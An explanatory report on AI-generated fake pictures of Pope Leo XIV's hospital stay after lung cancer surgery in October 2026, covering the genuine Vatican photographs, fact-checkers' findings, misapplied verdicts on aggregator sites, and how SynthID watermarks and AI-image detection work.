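# The AI-generated fake images of Pope Leo XIV in hospital, October 2026

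## Why was Pope Leo in hospital, and what was the public shown?

In October 2026, AI-generated pictures circulated online that falsely appeared to show Pope Leo XIV's hospital room in Rome. Leo, born Robert Prevost in the United States, had led the Catholic Church for 17 months. He was in fact a patient at the Agostino Gemelli university hospital, usually called the Gemelli, where surgeons had removed part of his right lung because of cancer. The public had no genuine photographs of him from that week until almost three days after the operation.

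### From the nodule to the discharge

Leo himself broke the news on Sunday 11 October, when he told the crowd in St Peter's Square at the Angelus, a public noon prayer, that doctors had caught a small nodule in his lung very early and that he would have an operation within days. The Catholic news site ICN printed his words in English in *Pope Leo to undergo 'localised' operation on his lung*. It also quoted Matteo Bruni, director of the Holy See Press Office, who expected the recovery to take about a week.

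Leo did not mention cancer. A lung nodule is an abnormal spot less than 3 centimetres across, and many are harmless. A lung cancer specialist told the Associated Press in *Pope Leo XIV says he will undergo surgery in the coming days* (2026) that benign and cancerous nodules can look alike on a scan, so sometimes doctors can tell which kind it is only by removing it. Leo was 71, played tennis every week and had no known health problems.

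Leo entered the Gemelli around 1 p.m. on Tuesday 13 October, according to O’Connell (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV admitted to hospital for lung surgery today*, and surgeons operated that afternoon. The fullest account of the operation is the bulletin the Holy See Press Office (2026) issued that day on behalf of Luigi Carbone, the pope's personal physician, and Stefano Margaritora, who led the surgical team. Guided by a video camera, the surgeons removed the lower lobe of the right lung. Tissue examined during the operation confirmed lung adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, which earlier tests had led them to suspect. The operation took about ninety minutes, and Leo spent about three hours in the operating theatre. There were no complications. He woke normally and, after a short period of observation, returned to his room on the tenth floor.

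The doctors removed a whole lobe of the pope's lung, which was more than Sunday's announcement had led people to expect. They wrote that they did this to make the procedure "radical", which in surgery means removing all of the diseased tissue. Vin Gupta, a lung specialist not involved in the pope's care, told NPR that the larger operation was not in itself a bad sign (*Pope Leo XIV leaves hospital days after lung cancer surgery*, 2026). He thought that starting treatment with surgery suggested the cancer was at an early stage.

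But that was an outsider's reading, and on 16 October the pope's own doctors were still waiting for tests to show whether the cancer had spread beyond the lobe and whether Leo needed more treatment, the Associated Press reported in *First images released of Pope Leo celebrating Mass at hospital* (2026). The day before, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, had surprised some observers by saying Leo would "adjust his pontificate, if it needs to be adjusted".

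Written news, meanwhile, came every day:

- **14 October.** Leo was making "a normal postoperative recovery", and he joined other priests in celebrating Mass in the hospital chapel, O’Connell (2026) reported in *Pope Leo concelebrated Mass in hospital chapel*.
- **15 October.** Routine checks gave normal results, and a chest X-ray showed the lung recovering well. Leo did a full set of physiotherapy exercises and in the afternoon held a work meeting with Monsignor Paolo Rudelli, a senior Vatican official. Vatican News printed the bulletin in *La salud del Papa* (2026).
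- **16 October.** Tests confirmed "continued improvement", and Leo could manage his normal daily activities without help.
- **17 October.** After blood tests and another chest X-ray that morning, the doctors declared him fit to leave.

Leo walked out of hospital at about 3:30 that Saturday afternoon, on his fifth day there and some days sooner than the Vatican had forecast (Catholic Standard, *Pope Leo XIV discharged from hospital early following lung cancer surgery*). The next day he led the Angelus from his usual window in the Apostolic Palace (Mares, 2026, *Pope Leo returns to Vatican window for Angelus*). Tens of thousands of people in the square cheered and applauded him, according to the Austrian agency Kathpress (*Vatikan*).

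On 21 October, Zazoom's *Papa Leone XIV il bollettino del Gemelli* (2026) relayed a bulletin stating that Leo needed no further therapy, which settled the open medical question.

The illness disrupted little of Leo's travel or work. The Vatican cancelled his audiences up to and including 20 October. There was more doubt about his tour of Uruguay, Argentina and Peru, planned for 6 to 17 November. It was the longest journey of his pontificate, with a dozen flights covering about 31,000 kilometres. The doctors who ruled out further treatment also saw no reason for him to stay at home (Winfield, *A still-recovering pope will head home to Latin America*, 2026). The Vatican confirmed the tour on 26 October and announced no changes (ABC News, *Vatican confirms Pope Leo's Latin America trip after post-surgery checkup*, 2026). Leo landed in Uruguay on 6 November, 24 days after the operation. He told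 journalists on the plane that he had never doubted he would go (The Tablet, *Pope Leo Arrives in Uruguay*, 2026).

### The genuine pictures

On 16 October CBS News published *New photos show Pope Leo celebrating Mass at hospital* (2026) and described the photographs as the first of the pope since his surgery. They belong to a short series:

| Date and Rome time | What the pictures show | Who took them | Source |
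| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 October, around 1 p.m. | Leo arriving at the Gemelli, before the operation | Press photographers, among them Gregorio Borgia of the Associated Press | Associated Press |
| 16 October, by 2:51 p.m. | Leo celebrating Mass in the hospital | Vatican Media | Associated Press |
| 16 October | Get-well notes to Leo from patients in the children's cancer ward | Released by the Vatican | CBS News |
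| 17 October, from about 3:30 p.m. | Leo walking out of the hospital, then waving from a car as he returned to the Vatican | Reuters photographers Stoyan Nenov, Yara Nardi and Guglielmo Mangiapane | Catholic Standard |

In the photographs of the Mass, Leo stands at an altar in green vestments. In one of them, his personal secretary, Monsignor Edgard Iván Rimaycuna Inga, is beside him. Some news organisations called the place a small chapel, and others called it a makeshift one. According to Arocho Esteves (2026), in *Vatican releases first photos of Pope Leo celebrating Mass at hospital*, the press office described it as a room on the tenth floor, where off-duty medical staff and members of the Vatican Gendarmerie, the city state's police, attended the service. The room was separate from the pope's bedroom, which was on the same floor.

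The Vatican released the photographs early in the afternoon, less than three hours after Leo began celebrating the Mass at noon. The reports do not include the exact time, so this estimate comes from timestamps on news pages. The Italian agency LaPresse posted *Papa Leone XIV, i medici* (2026) at 2:31 p.m. and last changed it at 2:51 p.m., with a photograph of the Mass at the top. A Canadian broadcaster posted the Associated Press story at 1:13 p.m. Rome time and updated it at 2:59 p.m. under a headline about the images.

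The time the operation ended is a little less certain. PBS News' *Pope Leo undergoes successful surgery to remove lung nodule, Vatican says* (2026) was posted at 7:45 p.m. Rome time on 13 October. If the headline dates from that first posting, the operation was over by then, and the public waited roughly 65 to 67 hours for a picture of the pope after surgery. Press cameras had last captured him arriving at the hospital, just over three days before that picture appeared.

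News reports on Thursday 15 October described the pope's chest X-ray and physiotherapy, but newsrooms had no pictures of him in hospital and used other photographs. ICN ran *Pope Leo is making a good recovery* with a photograph of the hospital building. A Spanish-language paper in Washington ran that day's Vatican News bulletin under a picture of a woman outside the Gemelli, touching a card with Leo's portrait that stood beside a statue of John Paul II.

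### Who controls pictures from inside

Press photographers got pictures of Leo only when he was in public view, at the hospital entrance, on his way out and in the car. The published photographs from inside are credited to Vatican Media, the Holy See's photo and video service, and the captions name no individual photographer. News agencies distributed these pictures to their customers, which is why some captions read "Vatican Media via AP". The agency's name in such a caption means that it distributed the picture, not that one of its photographers was in the room.

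None of the coverage cites a written rule barring outside cameras from the papal rooms at the Gemelli, but the photo credits suggest that this was the practice, which left the public dependent on a single supplier of images. No independent photographer recorded how Leo looked after the operation until he walked out on Saturday, more than four days after he arrived. The pictures and video of him leaving on foot, unaided, were the first outside check on what the doctors had been writing all week.

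The Associated Press did not report why the Vatican released the photographs when it did. Bruni described the Mass and the homily, in which Leo thanked the hospital staff. Writing about the coming Angelus, the agency noted that such appearances have often reassured Catholics that a pope in hospital is well. The photographs probably served the same purpose, judging by their release on the day the doctors wrote that Leo could look after himself. The agency's coverage gives no sign that the Vatican released them in response to the fakes.

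### AI-generated images and deepfakes

The public did not see the pope's room during his stay, and none of the genuine photographs described here shows it. The room was on the tenth floor of the hospital, which keeps a special apartment for popes. Leo later told an Italian newspaper that he had read his breviary (the book of daily prayers that clergy use), another prayer book and the newspapers during his stay. The public learned little else about his time in the room.

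An AI-generated image is a picture that a generative model produces, usually from a written request or a reference photograph. A deepfake is an image, sound or video that someone has generated with AI, or a genuine recording that someone has altered with it. It must also resemble a real person, place or event and falsely seem authentic, so an obvious AI cartoon of a pope doesn't qualify.

Developers train image generators on very large collections of captioned pictures. The model learns statistical links between words and visual patterns, such as what tends to appear in pictures whose captions include "hospital bed" or a particular person's name. In one common design, the model starts from random visual noise and removes it in many small steps, each bringing the picture closer to the request.

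A pope is an easy subject for such a system. Photographers take his picture at almost every public appearance, from many angles and in much the same clothes, so a model may have learned his face from its training data. If it has not, a user can upload a photograph of him from the internet and ask the model to keep the face and change everything around it.

The room is even easier to generate. Without a photograph of the tenth floor of the Gemelli, the model can still produce a plausible bed, window and monitor from patterns in images of other hospital rooms, and match the light on the face to the light in the scene. Someone who has never seen the real room has nothing to compare the result with.

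## What did the fake pictures show, and how did they circulate?

The fake pictures appeared to show Leo in his hospital room after the operation. Famiglia Cristiana, an Italian Catholic weekly, and Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, reported that they were fake. Newtral published its report on Friday 16 October, the day the Vatican released its photographs of the Mass. Famiglia Cristiana's article dates from about the same time.

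Famiglia Cristiana's *Il Papa della Magnifica Humanitas in ospedale* (2026) has a headline about AI-generated photographs that "sneak" into the pope's room. In the summary below it, the magazine said the pictures were circulating online, were not real, and gave the impression that someone had violated Leo's privacy. It also connected them with the ethical concerns in *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's 2026 encyclical (a formal teaching letter), which deals with artificial intelligence.

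The supposed breach of privacy is the most specific detail on record about the scene. It suggests the pictures looked like snapshots taken by someone who had got into the room, rather than like the Vatican's photographs of the Mass.

Newtral reported in its headline that images of Leo in hospital after his lung operation were made with AI. Crónica Central's *Son falsas las primeras imágenes del papa León XIV difundidas como reales* (2026), a page on a Spanish news site, cites as evidence that Newtral's fact-checkers found SynthID, a digital watermark that some companies' AI tools add to their pictures.

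Newtral and Famiglia Cristiana probably saw at least some of the same pictures, since both described AI images of the pope in hospital at about the same time. But Newtral wrote for Spanish readers and Famiglia Cristiana for Italians, and several people could have made similar images that week. Newtral's watermark finding therefore covers only the pictures Newtral examined.

It is also unclear how much of each picture was invented. Famiglia Cristiana called the photographs "generated" in its headline but "manipulated" in the page's browser title. A manipulated picture starts from a genuine one, so Leo's face may have come from a real photograph. According to Crónica Central, Newtral concluded that AI had generated the pictures, which doesn't rule this out.

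### How far they spread

Famiglia Cristiana reports only that the pictures were "online" in its headline and summary. Neither that text nor Crónica Central's summary of Newtral's verdict names a platform or account, quotes the text posted with the pictures, or gives view or share counts. The coverage in Italian and Spanish suggests that the pictures reached speakers of both languages, though fact-checkers sometimes pick up images circulating mostly in another country.

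News searches in Italian, Spanish, English and Portuguese found no other report of the pictures, so there is no basis for calling them viral. The lack of reports is weak evidence about the size of the audience, because people also share pictures in private messages, where journalists can't count them. If the pictures had spread widely on English-language social media, somebody would probably have written about them, because English-language fact-checkers were already looking into false stories about Leo that week. One of them published a check on a different story on the same Friday.

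It is also not known who made the pictures or why. The SynthID watermark narrows down the software a little but does not identify the person who used it. Crónica Central called SynthID an OpenAI tool, but Google developed it, and OpenAI was already using it before Leo went into hospital, according to Libertad Digital's *Google abre al público su herramienta SynthID Detector* (2026). Maldita.es' *SynthID* (2026) names Google, OpenAI and the South Korean company Kakao among the companies whose tools produce content with the mark, so the pictures could have come from any of several widely available products.

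There is no known report of a response from the Vatican or the hospital. In August, though, Corriere Romagna's *Pioggia di meme su Papa Leone a Rimini* (2026) reported that the Vatican was irritated by a flood of memes about Leo in the seaside city of Rimini, including one of him having a cream pastry and a cappuccino in a bar. Officials may well have objected in October too, since a fake picture of a cancer patient in his room is more serious than a meme about breakfast.

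### Which came first, the fakes or the Vatican's photographs?

The fakes probably appeared before the Vatican's release. They were presented as showing Leo after surgery and were already circulating when Newtral published its fact-check on 16 October, so they most likely appeared between the evening of 13 October and some time on the 16th. But neither outlet is known to have given a date or time for the first post, and if someone made the pictures on the afternoon of the 16th, they could have appeared an hour or two after the Vatican's release.

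The time of the release itself, early that afternoon, is easier to establish. *Publican primera foto del papa León XIV tras cirugía* (2026), from the Colombian news site Pulzo, is timestamped 7:42 a.m. on 16 October, which is 2:42 p.m. in Rome if the timestamp uses Colombian time. The Spanish newspaper El Correo followed with a story on the Vatican's pictures, and the story's web address contains the time 15:08.

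The main photograph in Famiglia Cristiana's article shows Leo entering the Gemelli on 13 October. In the caption, the magazine said that images taken in the settings shown in the article were "the only real ones currently available" of his hospital stay. The photograph's file name contains the time 15:36 on 16 October. That is not a publication time, but it suggests that the magazine was still preparing the article almost an hour after Pulzo reported the Vatican's first photo.

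If the caption meant only the pictures of Leo's arrival, it was out of date by then. An editor could easily have written it that morning, when it was true, and not updated it. But the caption refers to "settings" in the plural and to the article as a whole, so it would have been correct if the article also included the Vatican's photographs of the Mass. Either way, the caption is poor evidence that the magazine published before the Vatican did.

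Crónica Central describes the fakes as pictures that had circulated as the first real snapshots of the pope after surgery. Its page mixes up two different sets of pictures, so the description is not reliable evidence for the order of events.

### A "false" verdict on genuine photographs

Crónica Central collects news stories, lists the outlets that covered each one and adds verdicts from fact-checkers. According to the headline of its page on the pictures, the first images of Leo "released as real" after his lung operation are false. The label "Fact checked" appears above the headline, and a link to Newtral appears below it.

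The underlying story is a different one, which the page identifies as "the Vatican releases images of Pope Leo XIV after his lung operation". The page's web address contains nearly the same words. The only coverage it lists is an El Correo article whose headline says the Vatican has published the first images of the pope since his operation. A reader who takes the page at face value will conclude that the Vatican released fake photographs and that Newtral caught it.

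Nothing supports Crónica Central's conclusion that the Vatican's photographs were AI-made. It applied a correct verdict about other pictures to them. Newtral's headline is about AI-made pictures of Leo in hospital and does not mention the Vatican. The Associated Press and CBS News both published the Vatican's photographs as genuine, and hospital staff had attended the Mass.

Other entries on the site suggest how this happened. One page has a web address about reception places for unaccompanied minors, which are the responsibility of Spain's regions, but its headline is that Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez did not open 300 centres for young migrants. The site apparently starts with an ordinary news story and replaces the headline after matching the story to a fact-check. This works when both are about the same claim. On 16 October there were two stories about images of Pope Leo after lung surgery,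 and the person or software that did the matching treated them as one. The page's error-reporting form includes an option for saying that the story is unrelated to the sources it cites.

Another Spanish site had cast doubt on true news about Leo three days earlier. Bulómetro, which describes itself as a fake news detector, uses AI to rate headlines. Its *Operación.El Vaticano confirma que el Papa León XIV tie* (2026) rates a report in the Spanish outlet Vozpópuli that the Vatican had confirmed the pope's lung cancer. The report was accurate, but Bulómetro marked it "imprecise", adding 30 points for the Vatican's confirmation and subtracting 25 for a lack of outside evidence. The site explains that the score reflects a headline's wording and not whether the event happened, but readers could easily miss that explanation under a warning sign.

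### The joke about JD Vance

Some of the false stories about Leo's health didn't depend on a convincing picture. In *Papa Leão XIV sentiu-se mal subitamente na Praça de São Pedro?*, published in the Portuguese newspaper Observador, Gomes (2026) rejected a social media post claiming that the pope had suddenly fallen ill in St Peter's Square and was fighting a "serious health battle". That was on 18 September, more than three weeks before Leo publicly mentioned the nodule.

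The other false story of the hospital week concerned US Vice President JD Vance. On 14 October the X account @DailyNoud posted a composite image and the claim that Vance was "set to visit" Leo after the pope's surgery and cancer diagnosis. The account describes itself as parody hip-hop news and adds, "These are fake stories." Two days later, Lead Stories' *NO Evidence JD Vance Is Scheduled To Visit Pope Leo XIV* (2026) traced the claim to that post.

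The joke refers to Vance's visit to Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, in April 2025, hours before Francis died of natural causes. People online made a running gag of the idea that the visit had killed him, and a comedian posed as Vance's sister and begged them to stop saying so. A Vance visit to another sick pope was obviously a punchline to anyone who knew the gag, but other people could take it for diplomatic news, because vice presidents do visit popes and Leo is American.

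To check the claim, a Lead Stories reporter searched Google News and the official accounts of Vance and his press secretary, and wrote to the White House. The reporter found no announcement of a trip on either account and no report of one from an established news outlet. Vance had posted only that his family was praying for the pope's recovery. Lead Stories did not name anyone who believed the post or give figures for its spread.

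The hospital pictures differed from the Vance post, which was a written claim about a future event. That post came from an account labelled as fiction, although people who saw only a screenshot could have missed the label. A vice president's foreign trip is also a public matter, so the lack of any announcement was strong evidence against the claim. A picture of the pope in his room, however, looks like evidence in itself. The Vatican announces no schedule of events in a patient's bedroom, and it had published no photograph of the room, so the kind of search that exposed the Vance story would have found nothing to confirm or refute the pictures. The fact-checkers at Newtral had to examine the image files.

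## How can anyone tell that the pictures were made by AI?

The only technical evidence on record is the SynthID watermark that Newtral found in the pictures. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, developed SynthID. Crónica Central mistook it for an OpenAI tool, an easy mistake because OpenAI had by then been adding it to its own images for almost five months.

### Which company's software?

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (19 May 2026) announced a partnership with Google to put the SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's API for developers. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) covered the news the next day. Google and Kakao also use the watermark, so an image that carries it could have come from any of several companies' tools.

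A SynthID watermark can help narrow down which company's tool made an image, because it can hold a short coded message called the payload. *SynthID-Image*, the technical paper on the system (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), explains that when several companies use the watermark as a service, the payload has to distinguish one customer's images from another's. OpenAI presumably relies on something similar in its public checker, a web page where anyone can upload a file to look for signals from OpenAI's tools only.

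So it matters which detector Newtral used, but Crónica Central doesn't say. A positive result from OpenAI's checker would mean that the pictures came from ChatGPT or another OpenAI product, and "an OpenAI tool" could be a garbled version of that. But Google has also opened a SynthID detector to the public, and Crónica Central may have credited the wrong company, so OpenAI is only a reasonable guess.

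Even a firm match with one company's tools would not show how much of a picture is invented. OpenAI says its checker looks for signs that its tools "processed" a file, which covers editing an existing picture as well as generating a new one. If someone uploaded a press photograph of Leo and asked ChatGPT to put him in a hospital bed, the result would normally carry the same watermark as a picture made from a written request alone, so the watermark can't show whether the hospital pictures started from real photographs of the pope.

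### How the watermark works

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for its colour. Small changes to those numbers are invisible to a viewer. If the changes follow a pattern that software can recognise, the picture carries a hidden signal.

After an image generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder adds SynthID's pattern and returns a copy that looks the same. A second network, the detector, scores any picture for how strongly the pattern is present, without needing the unmarked original or the written request behind it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use one watermark for all its generators and replace a generator without changing the watermark. By October 2025, SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

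Engineers train the encoder and the detector together. Call the original picture *x*, the marked copy *f(x)*, and an ordinary edit such as a crop *τ*. The detector *g* should answer +1 when a mark is present and −1 when it isn't. Training pushes the two networks towards

- *g(τ(f(x)))* = +1, so that the detector finds the mark even after an edit, and
- *g(τ(x))* = −1, so that it stays silent on an edited picture that never had one,

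on condition that *d(x, f(x))* ≤ *ε*. Here *d* measures how different two pictures look, and *ε* is the largest difference the engineers will accept. Without that condition, the encoder could succeed by stamping a large logo across the image.

The mark is meant to survive cropping and compression because images are randomly edited during training. If the pattern sat in one corner, cropping out that corner would remove it and the detector would make an error. If it depended on very fine detail, compression would erase it, since compression saves space by discarding detail that viewers barely notice. Training penalises both kinds of error, so the encoder learns to produce patterns that usually survive.

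The pattern also varies with the picture's content. Gowal and colleagues trained for this to make it hard to copy the mark from one picture to another.

To check that the mark was invisible, the developers put original and marked copies side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. They aimed for a success rate within 10 percentage points of the 50% expected from guessing. For the version of SynthID in their published tests, they also collected 10,000 ratings from outsiders, who looked for visible flaws in one picture at a time. SynthID added fewer flaws than any of the seven rival systems they tested.

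The operator sets a threshold score above which the detector reports a picture as marked. Marked pictures tend to score high and unmarked ones low, but heavy editing can lower a marked picture's score. A low threshold catches more damaged marks but also produces more false positives, which are reports of a mark in pictures that have none. Operators usually run the detector on a large set of pictures known to be unmarked and choose the score that only a tiny share of them exceeds.

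Gowal and colleagues describe a version of this that uses ranking. The operator scores *n* unmarked pictures and counts how many, *k*, score at least as high as the picture in question. The quantity (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1) shows how unusual that score would be for an unmarked picture. With invented numbers, if 4 out of 9,999 unmarked pictures score that high, the result is 5 / 10,000, or 0.05%. An operator who tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would report a mark. The operator can also make the same comparison with marked pictures, and have the detector give no answer when a score is doubtful.

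### How well it holds up

The published results are for SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partner companies. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the version it uses, but it is probably this one. The researchers marked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and applied 30 kinds of edit that anyone can make on a phone or computer. They tested each edit at random strengths and again at its harshest setting. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly reported a mark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest edits.

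| Edits applied | Marks SynthID-O found | Marks WAM found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, harshest strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Changes of shape or position, harshest | 99.97% | 76.04% |
| Loss of image quality, harshest | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Several edits combined, harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% |

WAM, whose code Meta's researchers have published, was the strongest rival to SynthID-O overall. It worked well on poor-quality images but missed many marks when edits changed the picture's geometry or were combined. Combined edits matter most for pictures like those of the pope, because people crop them, add captions, take screenshots and send them through several apps. In the hardest test of combined edits, SynthID-O missed about 2 marks in 100.

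Editing damaged the payload, the part of the watermark that identifies the company, more than the mark itself. SynthID-O can store 136 bits (ones and zeros) in a picture, and under the harshest combined edits the detector read 89.46% of them correctly, leaving about 14 wrong per picture before any error correction. The detector could therefore still clearly find SynthID in a heavily edited copy even if the payload is damaged.

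These results cover everyday edits. It is harder to protect a watermark from someone who sets out to defeat it, and Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible. They aimed to make attacks difficult and expensive. An attacker may want to remove the mark from a fake, or forge one on a genuine photograph so that a detector wrongly identifies it as AI-made. A company can guard against forgery by storing compact fingerprints of the pictures its tools generate and accepting a mark only if the picture also matches a fingerprint. The fingerprints take up storage, and the chance of a wrong match grows as more are added.

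Marks can also be lost accidentally. OpenAI's help page lists compression, cropping, noise and format conversion among the possible causes. This is compatible with the more optimistic results in the table, because the researchers limited their edits to those that left a usable picture, while pictures online may go through far worse. Some images never had a mark, because they were made before OpenAI adopted SynthID, with a product it doesn't cover, or with a tool from a company that doesn't use it. OpenAI's checker therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds nothing.

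### A worked example

Finding a watermark is much stronger evidence than not finding one. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures that supposedly show a pope in hospital, AI tools made 80, and 60 of those carry a watermark that the detector can find. The other 20 are genuine photographs, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Mark reported | No mark reported | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
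| AI-made | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Genuine | 0.02 | 19.98 | 20 |
| Total | 60.02 | 39.98 | 100 |

The 0.02 is an average, equal to one false alarm in every 50 batches like this. If the detector reports a mark, the chance that the picture is AI-made is 60 / 60.02, or about 99.97%. If it reports none, the chance that the picture is genuine is 19.98 / 39.98, or about 50%.

A missing mark is evidence that a picture is genuine, but only weak evidence. Before the check, a picture had a 20% chance of being genuine, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour of AI. A reported mark is 750 times as likely on an AI-made picture as on a genuine one (75% against 0.1%), which raises the odds to 3,000 to 1. A missing mark is about four times as likely on a genuine picture, which lowers them to about even.

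How far a positive result can be trusted depends on which pictures are run through the detector. A photo agency that checked a million genuine, unmarked photographs would get about 1,000 false alarms. If the archive also contained 100 marked fakes and the detector flagged them all, about one alarm in eleven would be correct. A positive result is much more likely to be correct when the picture was already suspicious, as pictures from inside a pope's hospital room were.

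Newtral's finding is the stronger kind of evidence. Crónica Central's summary also implies that more than one picture had the mark, which makes a fluke even less likely, although similar pictures could trigger the same error. The 99.97% figure applies to the example, not to the pictures of the pope, because nobody has reported how many of the pictures from that week were AI-made, and the public checkers may not use a 0.1% threshold. The example also leaves out forged marks and genuine photographs retouched with an AI tool.

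### Content Credentials

If the watermark had been missing, a checker could have looked for Content Credentials. These are cryptographically signed data attached to a file, in a format set by an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. They can include the tool that made the file, the date and later edits. Software can use the signature to verify which company signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

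This is much more than a watermark usually provides. The standard also works for genuine pictures, since some camera makers and news organisations are adopting it. Intact credentials from a Vatican camera would be evidence that a photograph was real, whereas SynthID can only expose fakes. None of the coverage mentions credentials on the Vatican's photographs of the Mass.

The record is stored alongside the pixels, not in them, so a screenshot doesn't copy it, and uploading, resizing or converting the file can destroy it. OpenAI therefore also adds a watermark to its images, which can survive when the record is gone. If the hospital pictures did come from ChatGPT, they probably started out with Content Credentials and lost them before reaching Newtral, or Newtral found them and Crónica Central didn't mention them.

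### Looking for mistakes

Most people who saw the pictures had neither a detector nor the original file, so they had to judge by eye. Early image generators made fakes fairly easy to spot, with extra fingers, garbled lettering, and tubes or straps that led nowhere. In February 2025, when Leo's predecessor, Francis, was in the Gemelli hospital with pneumonia, The Journal's *Image of Pope Francis with respirator mask was made with generative AI* judged one fake convincing at first glance but found details that gave it away. An absurd scene can also be a clue. EBU Spotlight's *Wave of content purporting to show Pope Francis in hospital is AI-generated* describes a TikTok video from the same weeks that showed several nuns in Francis's supposed hospital room, while the Vatican was calling his condition critical.

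Judging pictures by eye has become unreliable. In *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, Nightingale and Farid (2022) showed 315 people 128 faces each, some photographed and some synthetic. They sorted 48.2% correctly, no better than guessing. Another 219 people, given training and feedback, reached 59%. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports that 62% of about 287,000 answers were right in an online quiz taken by more than 12,500 people. The quiz included many kinds of picture, and people did best on portraits and worst on landscapes. Both experiments used generators older than those available in October 2026, so people today would probably score lower on new images.

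With an error rate that high, people will also mistake genuine photographs for fakes. Motion blur, odd shadows and smeared detail from compression occur in real photographs, and a suspicious viewer will take them for signs of AI.

Comparing pictures with each other can work better than examining one alone. The day after Leo's operation, Wannenmacher (2026), in *Papst Leo XIV.: Kollaps-Bilder sind KI-Fälschungen*, checked a different set of fakes for the fact-checking site Mimikama. Two Facebook pages, Climate Now and Guided by Grace, had posted pictures of Leo collapsing in St Peter's Square with clergy holding him up. The ornament on the pope's red vestments, the helpers' clothes and the chair differed between the pictures, so they could not show the same moment.

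Wannenmacher pointed out that such differences don't by themselves prove that AI made the pictures, but he had other evidence. Facebook displayed the label "AI content" on the Guided by Grace post, even though its text began like urgent news. A reader had also sent him screenshots from Hive, a detection service, which rated both pictures 99.9% likely to be AI-generated.

Unlike a watermark detector, Hive estimates from a picture's appearance whether AI made it, so it can assess images that never had a watermark. But its 99.9% figure is the software's own confidence, not a measured error rate, and Wannenmacher, who had not repeated the tests, treated it only as supporting evidence. He also explained the 0% score for "deepfake" in the same screenshots. Hive uses that category for manipulated faces and scores fully generated pictures separately, so the 0% did not mean the images were real, though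 a screenshot cropped to that line could have suggested that it did.

Gowal and colleagues consider detectors of this kind generally less reliable than watermarks, and note that even an accurate one usually can't show where a picture came from. A detector can still help when a check finds no watermark. In the worked example, roughly 40 pictures are unmarked, and half of them are genuine. If a detector like Hive were right about 95% of both kinds, it would flag 19 of the 20 fakes and clear 19 of the 20 genuine photographs. A flagged picture would then have a 95% chance of being fake, and a cleared one a 95% chance of being genuine, compared with 50% before the detector was used. The detector's 95% accuracy is also an invented figure, and the calculation assumes that it does no worse on unmarked fakes than on others.

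Crónica Central mentions no visible mistakes in the hospital pictures. Newtral may have listed some in its own report, but it is quite possible that there were none.

### Tracing the source

The remaining check is to find out where a picture came from. The checker looks for the earliest copy, often with a reverse image search, which finds other copies online. The checker then asks who posted it, whether that person could have been there with a camera, and whether anyone reliable has published the same scene.

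Finding an early copy also helps with the technical checks, because each repost can remove identifying marks. In September, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) examined a picture that appeared to show the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, posing with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The earliest versions contained an invisible watermark that pointed to Google's AI. They also showed case and document numbers, as if the picture came from the US Justice Department's Epstein files. Lead Stories searched for the numbers in the department's online library and found no match. This check needed no special software and would have worked without the watermark.

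The hospital pictures are not known to have contained anything so easy to look up. But Vatican Media was the only supplier of photographs from inside the Gemelli, so a genuine picture of Leo there had very few possible sources. Readers could in effect use Famiglia Cristiana's caption about the only real images to check a picture's source, because none of the settings it covered was the pope's room.

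A real photo taken secretly by a visitor and leaked would also have failed these source checks, because it would have appeared online with no credit and no confirmation from the Vatican. The watermark was needed to show that the pictures came from an AI tool, because source checks could show only that they were unconfirmed.

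## Why does a pope's illness attract fake pictures?

A common explanation for fakes like these is that the Vatican stays silent about a pope's illness, people want to know more, and somebody invents what is missing. Past cases give this idea some support. Martínez Otón and Del Pino Díaz (2025), in *El Vaticano en la era postmediática*, note that incomplete or distorted information about the deaths of Paul VI and John Paul I in 1978 fed conspiracy theories.

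In October 2026, though, the Vatican published news of Leo's health every day. The public still had no pictures, so the explanation fits this case only if the gap was visual.

Even so, this explanation can't account for every fake picture of a pope. The Facebook images that Wannenmacher examined that week showed Leo collapsing in St Peter's Square, one of the most photographed places in the world. A fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer coat went viral, though it had nothing to do with his health. The Journal recalled that Francis mentioned the picture in his memoir, writing, "I myself have ended up as the object of one."

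People have more reason to pay attention when a pope is seriously ill, because popes normally serve until they die and the illness immediately raises the question of who will lead the Church next. Martínez Otón and Del Pino Díaz found that the Vatican, in its 2025 updates on Francis, kept mentioning that he was alert, praying, signing documents and making appointments. They think press officers did this partly to head off speculation that he would resign.

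### The rule on photographing a sick pope

Church law forbids anyone to photograph or film the pope "either on his sickbed or after death", or to record his words for later reproduction. John Paul II set this rule in paragraph 30 of *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996), the papal law that governs the period between one pope's death and the election of the next. The news coverage of Leo's hospital stay did not cite the rule.

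The paragraph allows one exception. After a pope dies, anyone who wants to photograph the body for documentary purposes can ask the Camerlengo, the cardinal who manages the Holy See's property and affairs until there is a new pope. He may agree only if the body is dressed in pontifical vestments. The paragraph has no such procedure for a pope who is ill.

It is less clear how ill a pope has to be for the ban to apply. John Paul II was probably thinking of a final illness, although "sickbed", read literally, also covers a pope in bed with flu. The paragraph is in the chapter on funeral rites, between an instruction for bringing home the body of a pope who dies outside Rome and a ban on living in his private apartment after the burial. Catholic Answers' *The Next Conclave*, written while John Paul II was still alive, also took it to mean a final illness, describing a ban on photographs of the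 "dying pontiff" and recordings of his last words.

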